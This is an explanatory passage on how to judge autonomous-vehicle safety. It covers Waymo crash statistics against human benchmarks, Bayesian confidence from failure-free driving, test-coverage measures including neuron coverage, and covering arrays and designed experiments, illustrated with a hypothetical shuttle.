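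Driving 275 million miles shows that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers only if nobody has died over that distance. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million. Waymo reports fatal crashes together with serious-injury crashes, not separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. The benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's published comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas.

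Injuries reach statistical significance much sooner because there are more of them. Under the 3/n rule, even a fleet with no events cannot show that it is better than human drivers until it has driven a distance over which they would be expected to have at least three. The table gives the numbers of crashes that Waymo's percentages imply for the 271.3 million miles.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
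|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

Chance could not plausibly explain any of these differences. At the average US rate, however, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, so even a perfect record would barely have met the test. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in Atlanta, where Waymo had driven 5.4 million miles by March and had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. It had no crashes causing serious injury or death, but human drivers would have been expected to have only 1.2 over that distance and would have had none about 30% of the time.

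An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the overall result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined about 50 million miles that Waymo drove between 2021 and 2024. They read the reports of every crash involving highly automated vehicles in that period and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. By that standard Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Neither Waymo nor any other company in the data reported a fatal crash. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so the lack of any is also weak evidence about deaths.

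The numbers for particular kinds of crash were even smaller. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. It had one crash with a pedestrian, and the range again included the human rate. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 are large enough to settle more of this, at least for injuries. They show seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, against an expected 93, and nine that injured a cyclist, against an expected 65. An average over all driving can therefore become convincing years before there is enough data to judge a single kind of encounter, such as the one at the shuttle's crossing.

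### Is the human benchmark fair?

Human drivers do not report all their crashes, while Waymo has to report even minor ones. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. That estimate is based on national data and may not fit each city. Waymo makes no correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, where it expects any missing reports to make the human record look better than it is. Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by judging each of Waymo's crashes, and still found a large difference. Their method is subjective, and they warn that it cannot keep up as fleets grow, because people have to read every report.

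A second criticism, made in Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing driving as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles alert, sober people drive. In other research, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road.

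This effect can be roughly estimated from the shares of fatal crashes that Kalra and Paddock cite as involving alcohol (41%), distraction (10%) and tiredness (2.5%). If the same shares applied to serious injuries, and removing those drivers prevented all their crashes, the expected number in the table would fall from 58 to about 27, compared with Waymo's three.

Many of Waymo's cars are also empty, so fewer people are inside to get hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is in the seat. Airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. Even if half of all Waymo's miles were empty and had produced no injuries, its injury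 rate on the other half would still be about 64% below the human benchmark. Empty cars therefore explain some, but not most, of the difference.

Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. It also cannot reliably compare its cars with taxi or ride-hail drivers, because nobody publishes those drivers' crashes and mileage in enough detail.

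A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York City's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the finding, notes that a single incident makes up a third of the case against Waymo. If the case rests on three crashes, the 95% range for the ratio is about 0.3 to 4.4, even assuming the ride-hail rate is known exactly. That range would be too wide to show whether Waymo was better or worse than those drivers.

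Some critics object to the kinds of mistake the cars make. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, gives the example of driving into floodwater, which a person would avoid. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* raises the question of how often such mistakes happen compared with ordinary human ones. Waymo's totals include any of these mistakes that caused an injury, so the mistakes cannot reverse the overall result. They still matter to a regulator deciding whether the cars may drive in a place that floods.

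Waymo and Teoh and colleagues both say that having fewer crashes than people do is different from being safe enough. Waymo claims in its safety case, before each release, that the system is safe enough. Mileage can confirm that claim only after passengers and pedestrians have already taken the risk.

### Adding the evidence from before the trial

By the time a driverless vehicle goes on the road, its developers have reviewed its design and tested it in simulation and on a track. Strigini and his colleagues therefore study how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence people already have. Ordinary Bayesian inference can calculate this, but it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few teams could justify so many numbers, and small changes to them can produce a much more reassuring answer. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements that assessors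 can defend, and makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the shuttle must fail no more than once in 10,000 approaches. From the earlier evidence, the assessors are 90% confident that it fails no more than once in 100,000. They will not commit themselves further. In the least favourable case, the 90% belongs to a shuttle that fails exactly once in 100,000 approaches. The other 10% belongs to one that fails just over once in 10,000, since an unacceptable shuttle with that rate is the most likely to complete a long trial by luck. After n clean approaches, Bayes' rule gives the assessors' confidence that the shuttle meets the limit:

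0.9e^(−n/100,000) / (0.9e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1e^(−n/10,000)).

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 clean approaches, compared with 30,000 under the 3/n rule. The saving depends entirely on the starting figure.

| Initial confidence that the shuttle fails no more than once in 100,000 (illustrative) | Clean approaches needed for 95% confidence in one in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,000 |
| 50% | about 33,000 |
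| 90% | about 8,300 |

If the assessors stated 90% confidence at the start when their evidence justified only 50%, then after 8,300 clean approaches they would believe they had reached 95% confidence when only 68% was justified. Strigini accepts that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence people can have before it. The method makes this dependence explicit, so a regulator can ask what evidence supports the 90%.

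The earlier evidence also needs to show that the failure rate is some margin below the limit. If the assessors were 90% confident that the shuttle fails no more than once in 10,000, but could not say it was any better than that, no amount of failure-free driving would raise their worst-case confidence. A shuttle that meets the limit might fail exactly once in 10,000 and one that exceeds it very slightly more often, so both would be almost equally likely to produce a failure-free record.

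If the shuttle fails during the trial, the assessors' worst-case confidence falls to zero. Their statement allows for a shuttle that never fails, so the least favourable case now assigns the whole 90% to that possibility, which the failure rules out. To get a more useful answer, they would have had to state at the start the lowest failure rate they considered realistic.

### What a software update does to the record

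Suppose the shuttle has completed 30,000 approaches without a failure, but its makers updated the software nine times along the way, so that each of the ten versions drove 3,000. The 3/n rule still gives a limit of one in 10,000, but that limit applies to the average failure rate of the ten versions. The current version has only its own 3,000 approaches, which support a limit of one in 1,000. If the latest update introduced a fault that causes a failure once in 1,500 approaches, the shuttle would still have a 14% chance of completing 3,000 without one. The average over all ten versions could then be as low as one in 15,000, which is within the limit of one in 10,000, even though the current version's failure rate is more than six times that limit.

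Waymo combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that dividing them would leave too few for statistical tests, and that researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, such as automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. There is some evidence that its releases have performed similarly. Its results stayed much the same as it entered Atlanta and began serving airports, and Teoh and colleagues found a reduction in crashes close to the 64% that a 2017 study reported for its predecessor at Google. This consistency makes a serious decline less likely, but a decline in the newest release would take a long time to show up in an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

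The time needed to judge a release's safety depends on whether the measure is injury crashes or deaths. Over the four million miles the fleet drives each week, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo, at its recent rate, about three. A release that crashed as often as human drivers would stand out within a week or two. Judging by deaths would take much longer, because the fleet would need about 69 weeks on the same software to cover 275 million miles without one. A company that updates its software more often than that will replace each version before it has enough evidence.

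After an update, testers can still use what they learned about the old version. Suppose the shuttle's assessors were 90% confident that the old version failed no more than once in 100,000 approaches, and are 90% confident that the update has not made it worse. The two 10% doubts add up to at most 20%, so the assessors can be at least 80% confident that the new version also fails no more than once in 100,000 approaches. Starting from that 80%, and not counting the old version's approaches, they would need about 17,300 clean approaches to be 95% confident that the new version meets the limit of one failure in 10,000. That is about twice as many as the original version needed, but well below 30,000. Their confidence that the update has not made the shuttle worse must come from evidence about the change itself, such as a review of the altered code and a repeat of the tests it could affect.

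## What does it mean for tests to cover the operating conditions?

Coverage is the fraction of items on some list, such as lines of code, requirements or kinds of weather, that the tests have exercised. The same tests can score very differently against different lists. Suppose the shuttle's testers run only four test points. One combines the first level of every factor in the table (daylight, no rain, a dry road and so on), another combines all the second levels, and the other two combine the third and fourth levels. Each of the 40 factor values appears once, so the tests cover 100% of the values but only four of the 1,048,576 combinations, or about 0.0004%.

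Suppose the shuttle fails only at dusk with dirty lenses, when low sun scatters off the dirt and hides the pedestrian. One of the four tests takes place at dusk but with wet lenses, and another uses dirty lenses but takes place at night under street lamps. The shuttle passes all four, even though it would fail in one of every 16 possible combinations of conditions. Checking the tests against a list of all pairs of values would have revealed the gap, since the four tests cover only 180 of the 720 possible pairs.

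### Five lists to count against

| Coverage of | What 100% establishes | A fault it can miss (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Every line of the program has run at least once | The program has no code for people pushing prams |
| Requirements | Testers have checked every written requirement | Nobody wrote a requirement about pedestrians who turn back |
| Scenarios | The shuttle has gone through every listed sequence of events | A pedestrian sees the shuttle brake and stops in the road, which is not in the script |
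| Situations | At least one run has started in every cell of a grid of conditions | The shuttle fails between 17 and 18 km/h, but the run in that cell was at 16 |
| Operational design domain | Tests include every listed condition in which the shuttle is meant to work | The list has "rain", which the testers covered with drizzle, but the fault needs a cloudburst |

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, give the example of a robot car overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If the car's software has no logic for this, testers can reach full code coverage without trying it. They can also reach full requirement coverage without trying it if nobody thought to require it. Hawkins and Alexander favour situation coverage because people who list situations are less likely to repeat the developers' wrong assumptions. They define a situation as a starting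 state plus rules for what can happen next, so other road users can react to the car. Counting a category of situations as covered after one run still assumes that every situation in it would reveal the same faults, which they call a uniformity hypothesis.

Covering an operational design domain requires a list of what the domain contains. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) borrows a list of 95 types of traffic conflict from a large US study of human drivers. It has 17 types of rear-end conflict but only six for vehicles crossing on straight paths. A fleet that had encountered every rear-end type and nothing else would cover 18% of the list, while one that had encountered only the six crossing types would cover 6%, simply because the list divides rear-end conflicts more finely.

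The numerator can be wrong too. In the *SCOUT* project, people labelled the conflicts in short video clips, a large vision-language model learned to reproduce their labels, and a smaller model learned to reproduce the large model's labels from the vehicle's sensor data. This reduces the work of labelling, but a mistake at any stage can mark a conflict as covered when the vehicle never encountered it.

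### Equal cells or real frequencies

Suppose that 80% of the shuttle's approaches are dry, 12% have light rain, 6% steady rain and 2% heavy rain. Testers who have tried every condition except heavy rain have covered three of the four cells, or 75%. If they weight each cell by the operational profile, they have covered 98%. If all the failures happen in heavy rain, they have found none of them, however they measure coverage.

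If the shuttle never failed in the covered conditions, the weighted figure would limit its overall failure rate to at most 2%, the share of approaches left out. That limit is still 200 times the assumed rate of one in 10,000, and lowering it to that rate by coverage alone would mean covering 99.99% of approaches. Counting cells equally gives no such limit, but it is more useful for finding faults because an empty cell stands out however rare its conditions are.

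Graphs of traffic scenes can show this difference in real data. In *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) represent each road user as a node and join nodes with links such as "following", "alongside" or "oncoming". They defined 18 common patterns of two to five road users and searched for them in 17,000 scenes recorded in American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator. One pattern is a cut-out at an intersection, in which a vehicle leaves its lane and exposes the vehicle behind it to whatever is ahead. It appeared in 8.2% of the recorded scenes but only 0.3% (about six) of the simulated ones. On a checklist, the pattern would count as covered in both sets, although it was 27 times as common in the recorded scenes.

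Combinations of patterns had similar gaps. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of recorded scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. The researchers generated the simulated traffic with their own script, so the gaps come from that script and not necessarily from the simulator. Their 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes, which leaves many road users in arrangements outside the list. The study did not test any driving software, so it cannot show whether filling the gaps would reveal more faults.

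### Does higher coverage find more faults?

In an early experiment on this question, Hawkins and Alexander had a simulated car search for a target on maps with junctions, parked cars and moving traffic. They measured three distances on each map: from the car's start to the target, from the previous junction to the target, and from the target to the nearest obstacle. Dividing each distance into six bands gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. Their program generated 20,000 random maps and ran only those that fell into an empty cell. On average it filled about 170 cells, or 80%. With the same computing time, a program that ran every map it generated filled about 78 cells, or 36%.

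Both programs found all seven faults that the researchers had planted. Each map revealed an average of 5.05 faults with coverage guidance and 4.50 without it. In further experiments, differences in coverage accounted for only 17% of the variation in how many runs found a fault.

This was a weak test of the idea because the faults were easy to find. The researchers had planted 20 but used only seven that were easy to trigger, since the car had an accident in about a third of runs even with no planted fault. Coverage-guided runs had the largest advantage on two overtaking faults, which they found more often by 16 percentage points. The maps in those runs had longer routes and therefore probably more overtaking. The grid helped with faults that depended on its three distances, but it had no cells for weather or for how other drivers behave.

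Behaviour coverage counts what the other road users do. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared six kinds of simulated pedestrian on a road with an approaching car, counting the situations they created and the actions they took. Pedestrians who moved at random had very high coverage. But with one pedestrian on the road, only 3.8% of their tests were useful, meaning that the pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Pedestrians who had learned by trial and error to create such encounters did so in 16% of tests. Their coverage was lower partly because each test ended as soon as it became useful, which left them less time to do anything else. A useful test here is only an opportunity to find a fault, because the study did not take into account whether the car passed.

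### Coverage in generated simulations

Some newer simulators use a neural network, often called a world model, to generate the scene as the car drives through it. Testers who request a running pedestrian in heavy rain may get an empty street in sunshine. WM-Cov, a method described by Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore separates the conditions that testers requested, those that appeared (realised conditions), and those that appeared in valid runs, without simulator errors or duplicates. The last two give coverage figures with the same denominator:

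realised coverage = requested conditions that appeared / all requested conditions

valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions

If the shuttle's testers request 20 conditions, 15 appear, and three of those appear only in faulty runs, realised coverage is 75% and valid coverage is 60%.

Cui and colleagues asked a simulator called DriveArena for 360 drives, using two driving programs and six descriptions of weather and traffic. The simulator completed 304 of them. It completed 174 of the 180 five-second drives, but only 130 of the 180 drives of seven and a half seconds. Counting requested drives instead of completed ones would have overstated the number of longer tests by 38%. The researchers did not use these figures to judge how realistic the images were.

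They also took 1,219 dangerous-looking events from another simulator and compared ways of choosing 100 of them. Of the 1,219 events, 690 were artefacts, meaning that errors in the simulation had caused them.

| How the 100 events were chosen | Coverage score | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| For coverage only | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| For risk only | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
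| With WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Choosing tests for coverage alone filled most of the budget with simulator errors, while choosing for risk alone produced real failures of only a few kinds. WM-Cov avoided both problems, but its score subtracts points for events already labelled as artefacts, so the zero in the table depends on good labels. In an audit of 141 events, the labels matched exactly for only 41%, mainly because of disagreements over what counted as a duplicate. The audit found no errors in the artefact labels.

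### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network. The network does much the same arithmetic on every input, so a single photograph can make every line of the program run. In 2017 Pei and colleagues introduced DeepXplore, a testing tool that counts the network's activated units instead. A unit counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, and neuron coverage is the fraction of units activated. If testing activates 7,000 of the 10,000 units in the shuttle's pedestrian detector, neuron coverage is 70%.

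The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists many later versions of neuron coverage, up to 2024. Some divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. But a unit does not correspond to a traffic condition or a rule of the road, so there is no obvious reason why activating more units should reveal more faults. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) summarises the studies that questioned this link. Several found that higher coverage did not reliably go with better models. Harel and colleagues found that raising neuron coverage could make test inputs less natural, and that coverage could be negatively correlated with finding faults.

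Yuan and colleagues defended the general idea in 2023 and blamed the design of earlier measures. Applying a threshold to a unit's output discards most of its information, and counting units one by one ignores how they interact. Their replacement, NLC, adds up how much the outputs in each layer vary, separately and together. It outperformed the older measures in their experiments.

Kim and colleagues object that NLC is not a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring tests that don't raise the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If the tests at ±5 come first, all four count and the score is 62.5. If the tests at ±10 come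 first, the other two are ignored and the score is 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the scores differed by up to 10.4%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to report coverage as a percentage.

Kim and colleagues also dispute the evidence that NLC tracks the ability to find faults. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that slightly altered images that did not change the network's answers made a weaker test set than the originals. Kim and colleagues tried both kinds of image on 101 networks with planted faults. The originals exposed 44 of them and the altered images 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does not support ranking them lower.

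The newest evidence comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven coverage measures, including NLC, on five language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless random changes, which suggests that the measures mostly respond to novelty. Coverage tracked variety better, rising with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 set-ups and with the range of categories in 30. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests produced less than 5% more inputs that made the model fail. Neuron coverage can therefore help a tester notice that a set of inputs is repetitive, but a high score is poor evidence that few faults remain.

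### Does a pass carry over to other states?

All the measures so far depend on a passed test showing something about the cell it belongs to. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that for many autopilots it shows very little. Sometimes a car passes by luck. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and would collide only if both were within five metres of it. They will miss each other whenever one starts more than ten metres closer, even if the car under test ignores the other.

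Their main objection concerns the states a vehicle passes through during a test. In one simulated test, a car using the Carla autopilot started at 5 metres per second and safely accelerated through an intersection ahead of an approaching vehicle. After 2.7 metres, the car was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the other vehicle was 20.75 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The researchers then started a new test from exactly that position and speed. This time the car accelerated more gently and was hit.

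An autopilot is determinate if it would continue in the same way when started from any state along its path. The shuttle's steady braking is determinate because, once it has slowed from 25 to 20 km/h, it needs the same 5.1 metres to stop as if it had started at 20. An autopilot is rational if, whenever it passes a hard test, it also passes every easier one. A test is easier if every response that is safe in the hard test is also safe in the easier one, for example because the approaching car is farther away.

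Li and colleagues tested four modular autopilots and four learned, end-to-end ones.

| Condition broken | Modular autopilots | End-to-end autopilots |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Determinacy when accelerating | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Determinacy when braking | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The Apollo autopilot needed 26 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. This may be because the car that had slowed down had already detected the obstacle and begun to brake. At 27.5 metres per second a car covers 26 metres in just under a second, so a one-second delay before braking would account for the whole difference. A tester who could also copy the software's memory into the new test might find that the autopilot behaved consistently. But the tests would then have to cover the states of that memory too, which in the shuttle's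 case multiplied the number of combinations by a million.

Li and colleagues propose building autopilots that are rational and determinate, then testing the hardest cases that a vehicle can still handle. Suppose a car needs four seconds to reach the point where its path crosses a main road with a limit of 50 km/h. Traffic at the limit covers 56 metres in that time, so 56 metres is the smallest gap in which the car can safely go first. If a rational autopilot succeeds with that gap, testers can count all larger gaps as covered. If the autopilot is also determinate, a test from the farthest starting point covers the states along the way. A few starting speeds can stand for all those between them if starting faster never makes the car arrive later and similar conditions hold for its speed and braking. Coverage is then the share of manageable cases that the tests settle, and testers can raise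 it by choosing more closely spaced speeds.

The method applies to short encounters with one approaching vehicle that has priority and another stopped ahead, so it would not yet cover the pedestrians around the shuttle. It also depends on knowing that the autopilot meets the conditions. Engineers can make a conventional controller determinate by having it calculate each step only from the current state of the car and its surroundings. But Li and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end learned system. Sifakis (2026) adds in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that the behaviour of learned components emerges from millions of parameters instead of explicit rules, and that such components cannot by themselves guarantee failure rates as low as one in 100 million hours.

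Testers could try to check rationality by experiment, but this would use up much of the saving. In scenarios where the learned autopilots failed tests easier than ones they had passed, they did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one easier case in 1,000, testers would have to run about 3,000 randomly chosen easier cases without a failure. A shuttle that combines learned camera software with a conventional planner might meet both conditions when testers give the planner the true positions of everyone nearby. But on the road, the planner would depend on the camera software, whose responses between tested points are hard to predict.

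## How can a small set of tests represent a large set of conditions?

The shuttle's table contains 720 pairs of values, such as dusk with dirty lenses, but testers need far fewer than 720 tests to try them all, because each test sets a value for all ten factors and so covers 45 pairs. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. An array of strength 2 covers all the pairs, and one of strength 3 covers all 7,680 triples, 120 of which appear in each test.

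Covering all 720 pairs at 45 per test takes at least 16 tests, and covering all 7,680 triples at 120 per test takes at least 64. Testers could reach these minimums only if no combination appeared in more than one test.

### Building an array by hand

Suppose testers have four factors, light, rain, view and pedestrian, each with three levels numbered 0, 1 and 2, which makes 81 combinations. They write nine tests, one for each combination of light and rain. In each test, they add the light and rain numbers to get the view level, and add the light number to twice the rain number to get the pedestrian level. If a total is 3 or more, they subtract 3 until it is below 3.

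| Light | Rain | View | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| daylight (0) | none (0) | clear (0) | standing (0) |
| daylight (0) | light (1) | parked car (1) | running (2) |
| daylight (0) | heavy (2) | parked van (2) | walking (1) |
| dusk (1) | none (0) | parked car (1) | walking (1) |
| dusk (1) | light (1) | parked van (2) | standing (0) |
| dusk (1) | heavy (2) | clear (0) | running (2) |
| night (2) | none (0) | parked van (2) | running (2) |
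| night (2) | light (1) | clear (0) | walking (1) |
| night (2) | heavy (2) | parked car (1) | standing (0) |

Any two columns of the array contain all nine possible pairs of numbers. The numbers in any two columns determine the light and the rain, and each combination of light and rain appears in only one test, so no two tests can share a pair. But the array includes only nine of the 27 possible combinations of any three factors. For example, no test has someone running out from behind a van in heavy rain.

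Grömping (2026), in *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, builds an array of this kind from two Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. With four levels per factor, the same construction covers five factors in 16 tests. The shuttle has ten factors, so its testers could match each of the other five with a different twin among the first five and copy the twin's level number in all 16 tests. This covers every pair except those in which a factor and its twin have different level numbers. Twelve more tests cover those pairs by setting the first five factors to one level number and their twins to another, with a different combination in each test. The total of 28 tests would take less than two days of live testing.

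A slightly smaller array may exist, but not one with 16 tests. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Meagher, Naserasr and colleagues, 2019) gives minimum sizes of 19 tests for six four-level factors and 21 for seven, so ten need at least 21. To cover every triple, the daylight tests must contain every pair of values for the other nine factors, which also takes at least 21 tests. The same is true of the other three light levels, so the lower limit for triples rises to 84.

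With ten factors of four values each, as in the shuttle's case, 151 tests can cover every combination of values for any three factors, according to *Practical Combinatorial Testing* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Running them live would take about eight days.

Mathematicians know the smallest possible size for only some arrays. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, ran a computer for 512 days as part of a proof that 17 tests cannot cover all triples of 17 yes-or-no factors. Testers rarely need the smallest possible array, but they may be able to find a smaller one than their first. Grömping (2025), in *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing*, notes that the arrays in NIST's online library are often considerably larger than the smallest known.

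### What the array adds to random testing

According to NIST, covering all the shuttle's triples would take over 900 random tests. But 151 random tests would cover about 91% of them if each level is equally likely.

The array has a much larger advantage over tests drawn from the operational profile. As an invented example, suppose heavy rain occurs in 2% of approaches, a running pedestrian in 5% and a row of parked vans in 10%, independently of one another. If the shuttle fails whenever all three occur, it fails once in 10,000 approaches. A sample of 151 approaches from the profile has a 1.5% chance of including this combination, while the 151-test array is certain to include it. However, like other tests chosen to find faults, the array does not give a failure rate.

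Adding factors to an array requires few extra tests. In a NIST example, a panel with 34 on-off switches has 17 billion possible settings, but 33 tests cover all combinations of three switches and 85 cover all combinations of four. Raising the strength requires many more tests. The shuttle would need at least 256 to cover all combinations of four factors. Covering all combinations of six would take at least 4,096 tests, or more than 200 days of live testing. Testers therefore need some idea of how many factors a failure is likely to involve.

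### How many factors trigger a failure?

In 1999, NIST began studying how many factors it takes to trigger a software failure. For six kinds of software, the table gives the percentage of failures that people could trigger by setting no more than the stated number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
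| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

An array covering all triples would include the trigger for 95% of the shuttle software's failures if that software failed in the same way as the browser, and 74% if it failed like the collision-avoidance software. For any four factors, 151 tests can include at most 151 of the 256 combinations, so at least 41% remain untried.

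The data have limits. Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software (Kuhn, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*). The medical figures come from 15 years of US product recalls, but only 109 of the 342 software recalls had enough detail to count the conditions (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*). The other 233 could include the most complicated failures, since those are the hardest to reproduce. The browser and server data may instead overstate the number of conditions, because the researchers counted a condition as necessary when a bug report was unclear.

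Later data fit the pattern. In a tutorial, the Austrian research centre SBA Research (2019) presented results from database, server and operating-system software in which no failure involved more than six factors. Failures may involve few factors because most decisions in a program depend on few variables. Of 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer, though one depended on 19.

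An array also works reliably only if the fault appears every time its trigger does. The model car described earlier failed in only half of its identical runs. At that rate, testers would need five runs containing the trigger to have a 97% chance of seeing the fault. Testers can use an array in which every combination appears at least five times, but this takes many more tests.

### Does the pattern hold for autonomous systems?

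There is much less evidence for autonomous systems. Kuhn and colleagues report a study of the Remote Agent, software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Tests of all pairs of values found over 80% of the bugs that led to incorrect plans or to no plan at all, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interface. The study did not examine larger combinations.

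NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page updated in June 2026, recommends testing combinations of five to seven factors. It summarises a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering all three-factor combinations found every type of fault in automated driving functions, while random and search-based tests did not do so in every experiment. The comparison supports using covering arrays to test driving software, but does not show how many factors a typical driving failure involves.

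None of the six systems in the table relied on a neural network. Neural networks do not follow explicit rules, so the explanation based on branching statements does not apply to them. The pattern might still hold for conditions such as light and rain, but testers would have to confirm that for their own system. They could change one factor at a time in each failed simulation to see which changes make the failure disappear. NIST calls testing autonomous systems with neural networks an unsolved problem.

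Kuhn and colleagues also warn that covering arrays may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as a shuttle's does. NIST has developed sequence-covering arrays for such software. With five events, eight tests can cover every possible order of any three, while testing every order of all five takes 120. These arrays vary the order of events but not the time between them, so they would not distinguish a pedestrian who turns back after half a second from one who turns back after three.

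### Measuring the effect of each factor

Testers may want to know how much each factor matters, and not only whether a combination causes a failure. Engineers have long used designed experiments for this. *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing* (Kuhn and Reilly, 2002) describes the aim as getting the most information from an experiment by choosing the best combinations of factors.

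A full factorial design includes every combination of levels, and a fractional factorial design includes a carefully chosen subset. For example, testers measuring how long the shuttle takes to detect a pedestrian might vary three factors at two levels each and run four of the eight combinations.

| Lenses | Light | Passenger load | Delay (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | daylight | empty | 0.2 s |
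| clean | dusk | full | 0.2 s |
| dirty | daylight | full | 0.2 s |
| dirty | dusk | empty | 1.0 s |

The average delay is 0.2 seconds with a full shuttle and 0.6 with an empty one, so passengers appear to help it see. In this example, however, the load has no effect, and the delay rises only when dirty lenses and dusk occur together. To see why the design misleads, code the two levels of each factor as −1 and +1 and write the delay as

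b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₃x₁x₃ + b₂₃x₂x₃ + b₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃.

This model has eight unknown numbers, and four runs can determine only four of them. In these runs, x₃ (load) always equals −x₁x₂ (lenses times light), so the testers cannot separate the effect of load from the joint effect of lenses and light. Statisticians call such effects aliased. Running the other four combinations would separate them. The average delay over all eight would be 0.4 seconds at each load, showing that load has no effect on average.

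The four tests also form a covering array for pairs, so testers looking for failures would find the one-second delay even though the averages point to the wrong cause.

Ten two-level factors have ten single effects and 45 pair effects, which together with the average make 56 unknown numbers. A standard 32-run design can separate the single effects from the pair effects, but not all the pair effects from one another. A 128-run design can separate all 56 if the combined effects of three or more factors are negligible. These designs need a measured response, such as a delay or a stopping distance. If the testers recorded only passes and failures and the shuttle passed all 128 runs, they would learn nothing about which factors matter.

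### Spreading tests over continuous ranges

Speed and rainfall vary continuously, so testing only a few fixed levels leaves gaps. A Latin hypercube design divides each factor's range into as many equal slices as there are tests, then uses each slice once. For 15 tests of the shuttle between 10 and 25 km/h, each speed slice is 1 km/h wide. If rainfall runs from 0 to 45 millimetres an hour, each rain slice is 3 millimetres an hour wide. Testers shuffle the rain slices, pair them with the speed slices and choose a random speed and rainfall within each pair.

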